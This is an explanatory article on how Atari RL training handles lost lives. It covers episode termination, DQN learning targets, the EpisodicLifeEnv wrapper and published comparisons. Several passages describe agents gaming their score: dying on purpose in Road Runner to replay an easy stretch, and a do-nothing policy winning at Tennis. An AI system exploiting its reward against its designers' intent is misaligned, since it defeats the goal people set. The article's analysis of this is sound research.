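# Life-loss signals and deliberate agent deaths in Atari reinforcement learning

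## What are lives and episodes in Atari reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers often test agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Many of these games give the player several lives, so anyone training an agent must decide whether its attempt ends when it loses a life or only when the whole game is over. This choice affects how much reward the agent loses by dying. Some agents trained across several lives learned to die on purpose because dying raised their score.

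### The Arcade Learning Environment

Most of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012). They built it on top of Stella, a program that imitates the Atari console on an ordinary computer and can run a game up to a hundred times faster than real time. The console's screen has 160 by 210 pixels in 128 colours and updates sixty times a second. Its joystick has three positions on each of two axes, plus a single button, which makes eighteen possible actions, including doing nothing.

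Atari games don't output a reward, so the ALE has to supply one. For each game, it contains a short piece of code that reads the score and detects whether the game has ended. The reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous step. If the score rises from 300 to 400, the agent receives a reward of 100.

The agent receives a screen image, picks a joystick action, receives the next image and the reward, and picks again. In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented the best-known such agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Its neural network takes the four most recent screens as 84-by-84-pixel greyscale images and outputs one number for each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number. It chooses again every fourth frame, or fifteen times a second. Nobody programmed the rules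 of any game into it, yet on 29 of 49 games it reached more than three quarters of a professional games tester's score.

### Lives, respawning and game over

A life allows the player one failure. When the player fails with lives to spare, the game takes one away, returns the player to play (respawning) and continues with the same score. The game ends when no lives remain.

In Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick that breaks adds points. The player has five lives, according to the *Breakout* page in the manual of the ALE, which the Farama Foundation now maintains, and loses one when the ball slips past the paddle. The broken bricks stay broken, the score is kept, and the player serves a new ball with the fire button. Until that press, the screen is frozen, no reward comes and the game never ends,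 so an agent has to learn to serve, or its trainers have to add the press in code. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists Breakout as one of six games that need such a press after every lost life.

Road Runner, one of the games in which agents learned to die on purpose, has more complicated rules. The player starts with three lives and steers the cartoon bird along a desert road while Wile E. Coyote chases it. The Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* page lists seven ways to lose a life. The Coyote can catch the bird, carry it off in a rocket or shoot it with a cannon. A truck can hit it, a rock can fall on it, and it can step on a land mine or run off a cliff.

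Eating steel shot or a pile of birdseed earns the player 100 points, but eating steel shot lets the Coyote slow the Road Runner with a magnet. Getting the Coyote hit by a mine, a cannonball or a rock earns 200, and getting him hit by a truck earns 1,000. No event on the scoring list subtracts points.

Each level is much more dangerous than the last. Lobsterzelda (2019), in *Submission #6424*, a player's notes on a run planned frame by frame, calls Level 1 a tutorial because the Coyote never catches a bird that keeps running left. Level 2 has pits and land mines, and on Level 3 the Coyote puts on roller skates if he falls too far behind. Level 4 has guns and the rocket on a narrow road, and Level 6 has falling boulders. After Level 8 the levels repeat, with a copy of Level 5 in place of the tutorial. According to AtariProtos' *Road Runner*, a history of the cartridge, most people will be lucky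 to see four of the eight levels.

In Road Runner, where the player restarts after a death also matters. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used the game to test whether a human overseer could keep a learning agent from dying on Level 1. They write that players lose lives mainly by touching the Coyote, which is easy to avoid on Level 1 by running away. They also report that dying at a precise moment makes the player repeat part of Level 1, the easiest stretch of the game.

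### Episodes, returns and action values

An episode is the stretch of play over which researchers add up the agent's rewards, either to teach the agent or to score it. Within an episode the agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns to each situation an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training is a search for a policy with a high return. The return from a given moment is the sum of the rewards from then until the end of the episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, written γ and set somewhat below one, does the shrinking, since each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more:

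return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward on the current step, r₁ is the reward on the next step, and the sum ends at the last step of the episode.

Mnih and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Suppose a Road Runner agent eats a pile of seed now, for 100 points, and a truck flattens the Coyote ten steps later, for 1,000. The later reward counts as 0.99¹⁰ × 1,000, or about 904, so the return is about 1,004. If the truck hits the Coyote after 450 steps instead, which is thirty seconds of play at DQN's pace, the same 1,000 points count as about 11 and the return is about 111. If the episode ends before the truck arrives, the return is only the 100 points for the seed, even if the game continues and the truck hits the Coyote.

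An action's value is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on. DQN outputs an estimate of each action's value under the best possible policy, so it makes sense for the agent to pick the action with the highest estimate. A dangerous action gets a low estimate only if the returns that follow it are low.

### Training and evaluation

Researchers run an agent in two modes, training and evaluation. During training, the policy changes with experience, and the agent takes some actions at random to discover their effects. During evaluation, learning stops and the researchers record the agent's score. Bellemare and colleagues trained their agents for 5,000 episodes on each game, then averaged the score over 500 evaluation episodes. Mnih and colleagues trained DQN on about 38 days' worth of play for each game, then had it play 30 games of up to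 five minutes each.

Training and evaluation may count rewards differently. Evaluation normally uses the undiscounted score, but Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, points out that most agents are optimising something else. Agents are trained on discounted rewards because they generally play better that way, even when the final score is undiscounted, according to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Mnih and colleagues added a second difference by clipping rewards in training only. Every gain counted as +1 and every loss as −1, so in Road Runner, DQN received the same reward for collecting a pile of seed as for a truck hitting the Coyote.

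A training episode may end when the agent loses a life, while an evaluation episode continues until the agent has lost all its lives. A full game of Breakout, which has five balls, then counts as five episodes for the learning algorithm but one for the published score.

### How the two conventions began

In the first ALE benchmark, published in a journal in 2013, Bellemare and colleagues ended both training and evaluation episodes when the game ended or after five minutes of play, whichever came first. Ending training episodes only when the game is over is called game-over termination. The ALE had no built-in alternative at the time, because early versions could not report how many lives a player had left. Version 0.5.0 added a function that does this, as the Farama Foundation notes in its answers to users.

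The other convention, introduced with DQN, is to end a training episode when the agent loses a life. In their methods section, Mnih and colleagues explain that for games with a life counter, the emulator sends the number of remaining lives, "which is then used to mark the end of an episode during training". The information that a life has been lost is the life-loss signal, and ending training episodes on it is life-loss termination. For evaluation, they used whole games, within the five-minute limit.

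Mnih and colleagues give no reason for the choice in that sentence, which is easy to miss. The paper's abstract describes an agent that receives only the pixels and the game score. That is accurate for the network's inputs, but the learning algorithm also uses the life count to set the point after which no further reward counts. Elsewhere in the methods, Mnih and colleagues list the life count among the prior knowledge that their set-up relies on, along with the screen images, the score and the number of actions.

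Machado and colleagues give a likely reason for ending episodes when a life is lost. They write that agents often have difficulty learning what losing a life means when episodes end only at game over, and that ending the episode at that point could teach them to avoid it. They found both conventions in common use and recommended ending episodes only at game over, but the field did not settle on this. Castro compares the software libraries that most researchers now use to access the ALE. Dopamine and Gymnasium leave life-loss termination off by default, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 turn it on. Two researchers who report results on the same game may therefore have trained their agents on different problems without either having chosen a termination rule.

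### What a death costs

Whether an episode ends at each lost life or only at game over would matter much less if games gave a negative reward for dying. Some games do penalize failure immediately, such as Pong, where a missed ball brings a reward of −1. Mnih and colleagues show DQN's value estimate for a losing move in Pong falling to about −0.9 as the ball approaches. But a missed ball in Breakout brings a reward of zero, and none of the seven deaths in Road Runner reduces the score. In these games, a death hurts the player only by removing chances to earn more points, and a player with lives left can keep earning them.

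An agent that learns from the score has an incentive to stay alive or pursue the game's intended goal only if doing so improves its score. In Bellemare and colleagues' first results, a policy of doing nothing did best in Tennis, because a player who refuses to play never loses a point. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards while ignoring what a human would see as the goal. Whether dying is bad for such an agent depends on whether the game then ends or continues, perhaps in an easier section, and on whether the training code counts the rewards that follow.

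## How does ending an episode at each lost life change what the agent learns?

Life-loss termination changes only the learning target for the step on which the player dies, not the rules of the game. The agent's estimates for all the steps leading up to a death depend on that target.

### The learning target

DQN stores recent steps of play in a replay memory and learns from random batches of them. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, rebuilt the system and described details that its inventors had mentioned only briefly. Each stored step has five parts: the state s in which the agent acted, its action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and a terminal flag.

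For each step in a batch, the algorithm computes a target, which is the number that the network should have output for action a in state s:

target = r, if the terminal flag is on

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), if the terminal flag is off

Q(s′, a′) is the network's own estimate of the value of action a′ in the next state, and max picks the highest estimate. The algorithm then moves the network's output towards the target. It never has to add up a whole return. A reward raises the estimate for the step that earned it, which in later batches raises the estimate for the step before, and so on back through the episode. DQN takes the estimates on the right-hand side from an older copy of the network so that the targets don't shift with every adjustment.

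A terminal flag removes the next state's value from the target, leaving only the reward, so everything after that step counts as zero. This is correct at game over, but life-loss termination does the same when the player still has lives left. In Breakout, a missed ball earns no reward, so under life-loss termination the target for a miss is 0, whether the ball was the first or the last. Under game-over termination, the target for missing the first ball is 0.99 times the value of the next state, in which the player still has four balls to serve.

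Roderick and colleagues use two Breakout screens to show how ending the episode at each lost life affects a trained network's value estimates. On the first screen, the agent can still reach the ball whatever it does next, and the estimates for the different actions are close together. On the second, only moving left will save the ball, and the estimates are much further apart because every other action leads to a terminal state.

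Ending the episode at a lost life assumes that the value afterwards is zero. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) makes the general point that a learner cannot work out the value after termination, so somebody has to assume one, and that zero is neutral only if rewards average out to zero. Almost all Atari games give positive rewards, so zero is close to the lowest value a state can have, and an agent that learns from targets that use it tends to steer away from death. Negative rewards reverse the incentive, and an agent that loses points by staying alive will try to end the episode as quickly as possible, as *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes.

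### When dying pays

Under game-over termination, the rewards after a respawn stay in the sum, and sometimes they outweigh what the agent gives up. Write V for the value of playing on, counting everything that follows, including later deaths and the lives after them. Write W for the value of play from the moment it resumes after a respawn, and k for the number of steps until then. If the agent scores nothing in the meantime, dying now is worth γᵏW, and dying pays when

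γᵏ × W > V

Suppose playing on is worth 5 in total, and play after a respawn is worth 12 but starts 40 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay multiplies the 12 by 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so dying is worth about 8.0. Because this is more than 5, the agent dies, even if death itself earns no reward. Over many updates, the 12 passes back through the 40 steps of waiting, shrinking to 11.9, 11.8 and so on, until it reaches the last step on which the agent could still have saved itself.

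When the episode ends at each lost life, the agent's return no longer includes the forty steps after a death or the value of 12 that follows them. Dying is then worth 0, so the agent keeps playing as long as the rest of its current life has positive value.

An immediate penalty for dying can also deter the agent. Rewards after the respawn still count toward the total, so in this example the penalty has to exceed about 3.0, the difference between 8.0 and 5. Tensorforce offers both remedies. Its *Arcade Learning Environment* page lists a terminal flag for a lost life and a separate penalty, which is zero by default. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025) used a penalty when they trained an agent on the last level of Super Mario Galaxy, a Nintendo Wii game. The agent received −1 for losing a life and +1 for gaining one, and the episode continued until it ran out of lives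 or finished the level.

Choosing the size of a penalty is harder than the example suggests. Penalizing every death also lowers the 5 and the 12, because the agent will die again later and be penalized again, so the right size differs from one situation to the next. If the penalty is added before reward clipping, a penalty of 3.5 also becomes −1, which would be too small here.

On the last life, dying is worth 0 under either convention because no respawn follows, so the agent plays on. But it can make this exception only if it can tell from the screen that it is on its last life. If it can't, its estimate of the value of dying will settle near the average over all its lives. In a game with three lives, two of the three deaths lead to a respawn, so that average is two thirds of 8.0, or about 5.3. If the same figures held for every life, the agent would still choose to die, even on its last.

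### Why a respawn can be worth more than the current life

An agent that keeps playing instead of dying now will usually die and respawn later anyway, so an early death uses up a life sooner without adding one. Dying early can therefore help the agent only if the new life starts from a better position than it would have after a later death, or if the agent discounts future rewards and so benefits from starting the new life sooner.

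In Road Runner, a well-timed death improves the player's position by sending them back to repeat part of the easiest level. This can raise the final score as well as the return.

Delay alone can produce the values in the worked example. Suppose that if the agent plays on, it survives another 100 steps, dies, waits 40 steps and then starts the same new life, worth 12. That life is now 140 steps away, so it adds only about 2.9 to the value of playing on, and the other 2.1 of the 5 comes from the rest of the current life. If the agent dies at once, it gives up the 2.1 but starts the new life 100 steps sooner, which raises that life's present value from 2.9 to 8.0. The agent still ends up with fewer points, because it would have had the new life either way and loses whatever it could still have scored in the old one. Only a time limit on the game could make dying early worthwhile.

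A higher discount factor weakens this second motive. Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) trained Atari agents with a discount factor of 0.999 in *Observe and Look Further*. At that discount factor, if the new life is still worth 12, reaching it 100 steps sooner gains about 1.1 instead of 5.1. Because 1.1 is less than the 2.1 left in the current life, the agent plays on. But a higher discount factor does not prevent deliberate deaths that lead to a better position, and may even make them more attractive, because the agent gives more weight to distant rewards.

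### What life-loss termination leaves out

In the worked example, life-loss termination removes 8.0 from the value of dying, which is everything the agent could have earned after the respawn. Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, derived the same quantity for a car one tenth of normal size that learns to drive fast on a real track. When the car hits a wall, a separate controller gets it moving again within a few seconds. The usual learning target nevertheless treats the collision as the end of the episode. The value this leaves out is

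γ^(steps up to the collision + steps of recovery) × value after recovery

Honda and colleagues call this omitted value a "hidden collision penalty", because it acts like a penalty that nobody wrote into the reward. It gets larger as recovery gets faster, so it distorts values most in games where play resumes soon after a death. If the respawn in the worked example took 10 steps instead of 40, life-loss termination would leave out about 10.9 instead of 8.0.

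Honda and colleagues keep the value after recovery and discount it by the number of steps the recovery took, so a collision reduces the car's return only through the lost time and any penalty already in the reward function. The car learned to drive faster with this target than with the usual one. Ending episodes only at game over has much the same effect in Atari, because the agent steps through the respawn. Honda and colleagues also considered a target that keeps the later value but counts the whole recovery as one step. In the worked example, dying would then be worth 11.9, making it even more tempting than at 8.0.

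Life-loss termination does not prevent every deliberate death, because the target for a fatal step still includes the reward on that step. If a fatal move earned 3 points at once and the rest of the life were worth 2.1, the agent would choose to die. Roderick and colleagues write that the agent in effect learns from the signal that losing a life "should be avoided at all costs", which is slightly too strong. They also found it difficult to imagine a situation in which losing a life would be the best policy, although Road Runner seems to contain one.

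### The EpisodicLifeEnv wrapper

A common way to apply life-loss termination is a wrapper called EpisodicLifeEnv. The version in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers* is short. It stores the number of lives the player had after the previous step, and a variable, `was_real_done`, that records whether the game itself has ended. On every step, the code does the following:

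1. It passes the agent's action to the game and receives the next screen, the reward and the game's own end-of-episode flags.
2. It sets `was_real_done` to true if the game itself has ended, and to false otherwise.
3. It reads the current number of lives from the ALE.
4. If this number is lower than the stored one but still above zero, it turns the terminal flag on.
5. It replaces the stored number with the current one. This also covers bonus lives, because the next comparison then starts from the higher count.

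The wrapper ends an episode at a lost life only if the count of remaining lives is above zero, which excludes the last death. According to a comment in the code, this is because the count in Q*bert sometimes stays at zero for a few frames before the game reports that it is over. Without the condition, the wrapper would end the episode as soon as the count reached zero, while `was_real_done` was still false. The next reset would then continue the finished game, and the leftover frames could become a tiny extra episode. With the condition, the terminal flag for the last death comes when the game reports that it is over, a few frames late.

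*env.py*, the game-handling code of another Atari agent, contains the same condition and a comment naming the same game. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* list a fix for "termination issues in Q*Bert" in version 0.6.0 (December 2017) but give no details. Stable-Baselines3 still has the condition.

After a terminal flag, the training program calls the wrapper's reset function to begin the next episode. If `was_real_done` is true, the function starts a new game. Otherwise it sends the game a single "do nothing" action and returns the resulting screen as the first observation of the new episode. The score, the level and everything on the screen carry over from the previous life. Occasionally the "do nothing" action ends the game, and the function then starts a new one.

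In Breakout, the first reset starts a game and stores a count of five lives. When the agent misses a ball, the count falls to four, the terminal flag turns on, and the next reset continues the game with the same bricks missing. The same happens when the agent misses with four, three or two lives left. When it misses the last ball, the count falls to zero and the condition fails, but the episode still ends because the game is over, and the next reset starts a new game with a full wall.

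Other wrappers affect what happens between two lives. In Stable-Baselines3, EpisodicLifeEnv sits outside the wrapper that repeats each action for four frames, so the "do nothing" action normally lasts four frames too. FireResetEnv sits outside both and presses the fire button after every reset, which serves the next ball in Breakout. The code discards any reward from these extra steps.

Stable-Baselines3's documentation page *Atari Wrappers* gives the reason for ending an episode at each lost life, which is that it "helps value estimation". This is plausible because the network only has to predict the sum of rewards up to the next death, which is shorter and less variable than the sum for a whole game.

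### Four arrangements that papers confuse

Researchers use phrases such as "terminal on life loss" for several setups, which differ in what the learning algorithm stores when the agent loses a life but has others left, and in what the game does next.

| Arrangement | Learning target at the death | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Flag only in the replay memory | Reward alone | Play goes straight on |
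| Episode ends, game continues | Reward alone | The program calls reset, and the same game resumes |
| True restart | Reward alone | A new game starts with all lives |
| No signal | Reward plus discounted value of the next state | Play goes straight on |

Descriptions of how DQN treats a lost life vary. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) describes DQN as adding "artificial episode boundaries in the replay memory", which suggests that the lost life is flagged only in the memory. The comment at the top of EpisodicLifeEnv credits DeepMind, the company behind DQN, but describes ending the episode while the game continues.

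PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.transforms.gym_transforms* provides an "end-of-life" flag for marking lost lives only in the replay memory. The user substitutes it for the usual terminal flag when computing the learning target, and the code deliberately keeps it separate from the signals that reset the game. EnvPool's *Atari* page, part of the manual for a library that runs many games in parallel, describes another way to get the same result. The `zero_discount_on_life_loss` option sets the discount factor to zero on the step where a life is lost, so the target r + 0 × max Q(s′, a′) reduces to r. This option has no effect in the popular Gym interface, because Gym has no field for the discount factor.

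EnvPool also has an `episodic_life` option, which works like EpisodicLifeEnv. For an algorithm that learns from single steps, such as DQN, the two options give the same target at a death. With `episodic_life`, however, the program goes through a reset between lives, and its training log may show the score of each life where a reader expects the score of a whole game.

Starting a new game after each lost life is a bigger change. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, the reset function always does this, even if the player had lives left. The agent therefore plays only first lives. It reaches a late stage of the game only if it gets there without dying, and it never sees a respawn. The code doesn't check that the life count is above zero, and it doesn't need to, because a real restart clears Q*bert's leftover frames.

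Gymnasium and Stable-Baselines3 both have an option named `terminal_on_life_loss`, but after a lost life the game restarts in Gymnasium and continues in Stable-Baselines3. If a paper reports this setting without naming the library, readers cannot tell whether the game restarted after each lost life during training.

Clark and colleagues distinguish "life information", a flag that goes into the replay memory without resetting the episode, from termination on the loss of a life. The software now makes a similar distinction. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* describes two settings. `episodic_life` ends the episode at each lost life, while `life_loss_info` sends the terminal flag but resets the game only when all lives are gone. According to the guide, anyone who uses `life_loss_info` must report it.

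A setting can also fail to do what its name suggests. The ALE gained its parallel version in release 0.11.0, in April 2025. The release notes for 0.11.1, a month later, list a bug fix that makes an episode terminate when `episodic_life` is on. An agent trained on the earlier release with `episodic_life` on may therefore have learned from episodes that ended only at game over.

The effect also depends on whether a lost life is reported as a termination or a truncation. Truncation means that an episode stops for an outside reason, such as a time limit, so the learning algorithm should still add the value of the next state to the target. Release 0.8.0 of the ALE added a setting for "truncating on loss-of-life". Under this setting, an algorithm that handles truncation in the standard way does not treat a death as having zero value, even though the episode ends. EpisodicLifeEnv instead reports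 each lost life as a termination, which sets that value to zero.

Without a life-loss signal, the terminal flag appears only at game over, which makes deliberate death possible. Some researchers also remove the game-over signal, so the agent's sum of rewards continues from one game into the next.

### Risk aversion

Pohlen and colleagues point out that ending an episode at each lost life makes an agent risk averse, because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. They ended training episodes only at game over or after 50,000 steps, because their agents learned partly from recordings of an expert human player, who had kept playing after losing a life.

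An agent trained with life-loss termination is cautious because its training counts no reward after a lost life. It still picks the action with the highest expected return, so it isn't risk averse in the economists' sense. A risk-averse person would rather have a sure 5 than an even chance of 0 or 12, even though the gamble averages 6.

An agent in a good position might have 100 steps left in its current life, worth 6. As before, a new life worth 12 starts 40 steps after any death. Under life-loss termination, the agent loses the full 6 by dying now. Under game-over termination, playing on is worth 8.9 (6 from the current life plus 2.9 from the later respawn) and dying at once is worth 8.0, so the agent loses only 0.9 by dying.

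Suppose a detour would earn an extra 0.5 points at once but carries a one-in-ten chance of immediate death. Under life-loss termination, the risk lowers the expected return by a tenth of 6, or 0.6, which is more than the detour earns, so the agent stays on the safe path. Under game-over termination, the risk lowers it by only 0.09, so the agent takes the detour.

An agent trained with life-loss termination may be right to be cautious. If every new life is as good as any other and the game has no time limit, a death loses the player exactly the points that were left in the current life. Life-loss termination penalizes death by close to that amount, while game-over termination with a discount factor of 0.99 penalizes it too little. The life-loss penalty is wrong when the position after a respawn depends on when or where the player died. It also makes the agent too cautious under a tight time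 limit, where a quick death can save time that is worth more than the life.

### Start states that depend on the previous life

In standard reinforcement learning, each episode's starting state is drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of what happened in the previous episode. Roderick and colleagues note that life-loss termination breaks this rule when the game continues. In Breakout, the next episode starts with the bricks that were left when the agent missed the ball, so an agent that played well starts with fewer bricks than one that played badly. The starting states therefore depend on the agent's own policy and change as it learns.

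The damage to Q-learning is limited because the target for a step depends on the reward, the next state and the terminal flag, not on how the episode began. The mix of situations in the replay memory does change. Methods that adjust the policy directly are affected more, because they try to raise the average return from the starting states, and those states change whenever the policy does.

Continuing the game after a lost life also has the advantage that all its states remain reachable, as the Stable-Baselines3 documentation notes. An agent that usually loses its first life early can still practise the later stages on its second and third. If the game restarted after each lost life, every episode would have the same kind of beginning, but the agent would have to reach those stages on one life.

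Depending on the code, more than the position can carry over into the new episode. In *env.py*, a true reset blanks the stack of four recent screens that the network receives, but a reset after a lost life does not. The agent therefore chooses its first action from an observation that still contains three screens from the previous life, and these may show its death.

How the agent dies affects where its next life begins, but the terminal flag keeps the value of that starting point out of the learning target. In Breakout, for example, losing a ball with one brick left and losing it with fifty left both get a future value of zero. The agent therefore cannot learn to seek out deaths that lead to an easy stretch of the game or to avoid deaths that lead to a hard one.

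## Does the life-loss signal make agents play better?

Life-loss termination sped up learning for DQN and other early agents in games where points come steadily while the player survives. It appears to have lowered the score in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and lie behind dangerous obstacles. These findings date from 2016 and 2017 and rest on very few games. An ideal test would train two agents that differ only in the terminal flag, repeat the training several times and score both agents on whole games. Most published comparisons don't meet all of these conditions.

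### Breakout and Seaquest

Roderick and colleagues compared the two conventions with their rebuilt DQN in Breakout and in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and can lose a life by running into a shark. They trained each agent for 50 million steps, or 200 million frames, and tested it every 250,000 steps.

In Breakout, the agent with life-loss termination improved much faster than the one with game-over termination, which caught up about halfway through training but with much higher variance. In Seaquest, the agent with life-loss termination scored significantly higher throughout training. Roderick and colleagues note that Seaquest is the more complex game, with more moving objects and longer episodes.

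The signal probably helps early on because it fixes the target for every missed ball at zero from the first batch. Without it, the targets for all but the last miss depend on the network's estimates, which are little better than guesses early in training.

Game-over termination also narrows the gap in value between saving a ball and missing it, since a miss still leaves other balls to play. This may explain the higher variance. Roderick and colleagues observe that when actions have similar values, very small errors in the estimates can produce a very different policy.

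They call life-loss termination "essential" for matching the scores of Mnih and colleagues. Their Breakout result supports a weaker claim, because the agent trained without the life-loss signal caught up. They also published the comparison only as curves and didn't say how many runs each curve represents. The number of runs matters because DQN's scores vary widely even with unchanged settings. They report that an agent in Breakout may average more than 400 points and then, after more training, only about 200. Swings that large could explain part of the gap between the two Breakout curves, but they are a less convincing explanation for the lead in Seaquest, which lasted throughout training.

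The usual way of reporting DQN scores can hide this instability. Like Mnih and colleagues, they saved the network that did best in testing and reported its average score over 30 games. An agent that plays well only now and then can still get a good published score, so the benefit of steadier learning may not show up in the final results.

### Montezuma's Revenge

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan et al., 2016) reported the opposite effect in Montezuma's Revenge. Each level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Most agents published before this paper scored close to zero.

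Their agent, A3C+, builds on an algorithm called A3C, which trains a policy and a value estimate on sixteen copies of the game at once. A3C+ also rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens:

bonus = 0.01 / √(N + 0.01)

Here N is an estimate of how often the agent has seen similar screens. A completely new screen gives a bonus of 0.1, and a screen with a count of 100 gives about 0.001. The algorithm adds the bonus to the game's reward and limits the total to between −1 and +1.

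Bellemare and colleagues report A3C+'s average score after 200 million frames in four settings. Two of the settings used sticky actions, where the game has a one-in-four chance on each frame of repeating the agent's previous action.

| | With life-loss termination | Without life-loss termination |
|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| No sticky actions | 273.70 | 273.70 |

With sticky actions, the agent scored nearly eight times as much without the signal as with it. Its highest score without the signal was 3,600, while the maximum was 500 in the settings that Bellemare and colleagues chose for comparison. They add that losing a life in this game, and in most others, is very different from starting a new episode.

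Two separately trained agents are unlikely to average exactly 273.70 points each, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. The paper's main table of scores also gives 273.70 for the agent trained with the signal and without sticky actions, which makes the entry for the agent trained with neither more doubtful. If that entry is wrong, the paper doesn't show what effect the signal had when the game was deterministic.

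The main table also conflicts with the text on the sticky-action results. Bellemare and colleagues write that their experiments used sticky actions without the life-loss signal, and that the table adds results with the signal and without sticky actions for comparison. The sticky-action column should therefore list 1,127.05 for Montezuma's Revenge, but it lists 142.50, which the text gives as the score with the signal.

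Perhaps the agents in that column did use the signal, at least in this game. The two scores may instead be swapped in the text, in which case the signal helped. This seems less likely, because Bellemare and colleagues discuss and explain the gap, but the paper alone can't rule it out. Their sentence about maximum scores also mistakenly attributes both the 3,600 and the 500 to the sticky-action setting without the signal.

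Bellemare and colleagues call the finding anecdotal, and they don't say how many runs they averaged. In a game like this, an average can depend on whether one run happens to reach new rooms. In the same paper, a DQN-based agent with an exploration bonus averaged 3,439 points after 100 million frames, while one of its runs consistently scored 6,600. When the agent didn't get the life-loss signal, it scored about four times as much with sticky actions as without them, which is also odd because sticky actions usually make a game harder.

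The mix-up over the columns also makes the rest of the table hard to interpret. In Breakout, A3C scored 322 with sticky actions and 432 without. DQN scored 1,181 in Seaquest with sticky actions and 3,035 without, but in Road Runner it scored 31,614 with them and 24,933 without. These differences combine the effects of sticky actions and the life-loss signal if the text is right about the settings, but reflect sticky actions alone if both columns used the signal.

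### Why the signal could hurt exploration

There is still good reason to expect the signal to do harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose an agent can stay on a safe ledge, which is worth 1 in future bonuses, or try a jump that leads to new rooms worth 3. The jump succeeds one time in five. If it fails, the agent dies and starts a new life 40 steps later, which is also worth 1.

Under life-loss termination, the jump is worth 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, so the agent stays on the ledge. Under game-over termination with a discount factor of 0.99, failed jumps add 0.8 × 0.67 × 1, or about 0.54, for a total of 1.14, so the agent jumps. An agent that never tries the jump doesn't get better at it or collect the experience that would raise its estimate of the value of what lies beyond it.

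The signal would do the same in Breakout, but it does little harm there because the agent doesn't have to risk a ball to reach new rewards. The agent earns points by keeping the ball in play, which is also the safe choice.

### One setting, several algorithms

Castro and colleagues came closer to the ideal test in the paper that introduced the Dopamine library. They changed only whether an episode ended at the loss of a life or at game over, and averaged the results over five runs. They report that this choice can change an agent's score dramatically, though less so for DQN than for its successors, C51 and Rainbow. C51 predicts a whole distribution of possible returns, while DQN predicts only the average. Rainbow combines six improvements to DQN, including C51's.

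They found that the signal improved scores in some of the simpler games, but they presented the results only as curves, without numbers. They cited Bellemare and colleagues for the claim that it does harm in other games. The Montezuma's Revenge result has therefore had more influence than an anecdotal finding with inconsistent numbers normally would.

DQN was less affected than Rainbow, so results from one algorithm may not apply to another. A researcher who tested only DQN might conclude that the choice hardly matters and then use the same setting with Rainbow, where it matters more. The difference also matters for older rankings, because Castro and colleagues list the published versions of DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN, a successor to C51, as all using life-loss termination.

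In Seaquest, C51 led by a large margin under these published settings, while IQN seemed to lead under Dopamine's own defaults. In Space Invaders, the relative performance of the four algorithms looked unchanged. But the defaults also added sticky actions and changed how much the agents explored, so the change in the Seaquest ranking can't be attributed to the life-loss signal alone.

### Rainbow under stricter rules

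Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, retrained Rainbow under the rules that Machado and colleagues had recommended. They measured its scores against human world records in 58 games:

normalised score = (agent's score − random player's score) / |world record − random player's score|

A score of 0% means the agent plays no better than random, and 100% means it matches the record. In Road Runner, where the record used is 2,038,100 points, an agent that scores 50,000 points gets about 2.5%.

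Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% and a mean of 24.10%, and it beat the record in two games. In the new runs, the median was 2.61%, the mean was 17.09%, and Rainbow beat the record in one game. Both sets of agents were trained for 200 million frames and were allowed up to 30 minutes per game.

The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.8 points that separated DQN from Rainbow when both followed the same rules. This drop can't be attributed to removing the life-loss signal alone, because three settings changed at once. The new agents learned without the signal, played with sticky actions and could use all 18 joystick actions, whereas the original Rainbow had used only the actions that have an effect in each game. Sticky actions alone would probably have lowered the scores, since Castro and colleagues found that they typically do.

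Toromanoff and colleagues also used their own version of the code and a different scoring method. They averaged 100 consecutive training episodes, while the original Rainbow results came from the best policy found during training, which tends to give higher scores.

Chance is less likely to explain the whole drop. Toromanoff and colleagues trained only one agent for most games, but they trained five for each of 14 games, and the median over those games varied with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. The stricter rules together probably lowered Rainbow's scores, but nobody can tell from this experiment how much of the drop is due to the life-loss signal.

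### Pressing a key after losing a life

Some games complicate even a comparison that changes only one option. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that many games require a key press after a lost life, and an agent that doesn't press the key can stay stuck for a long time, filling its replay memory with useless steps. They argue that ending episodes only at game over makes the problem worse, and that the key press is probably even harder to learn when the agent has all 18 actions to choose from.

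In Breakout, a wrapper that presses the fire button after every reset serves all five balls under life-loss termination, because each lost life triggers a reset. Under game-over termination, it serves only the first ball, and the agent has to learn to serve the other four. Comparing the two with this wrapper therefore measures the combined effect of a different learning target and automatic serves.

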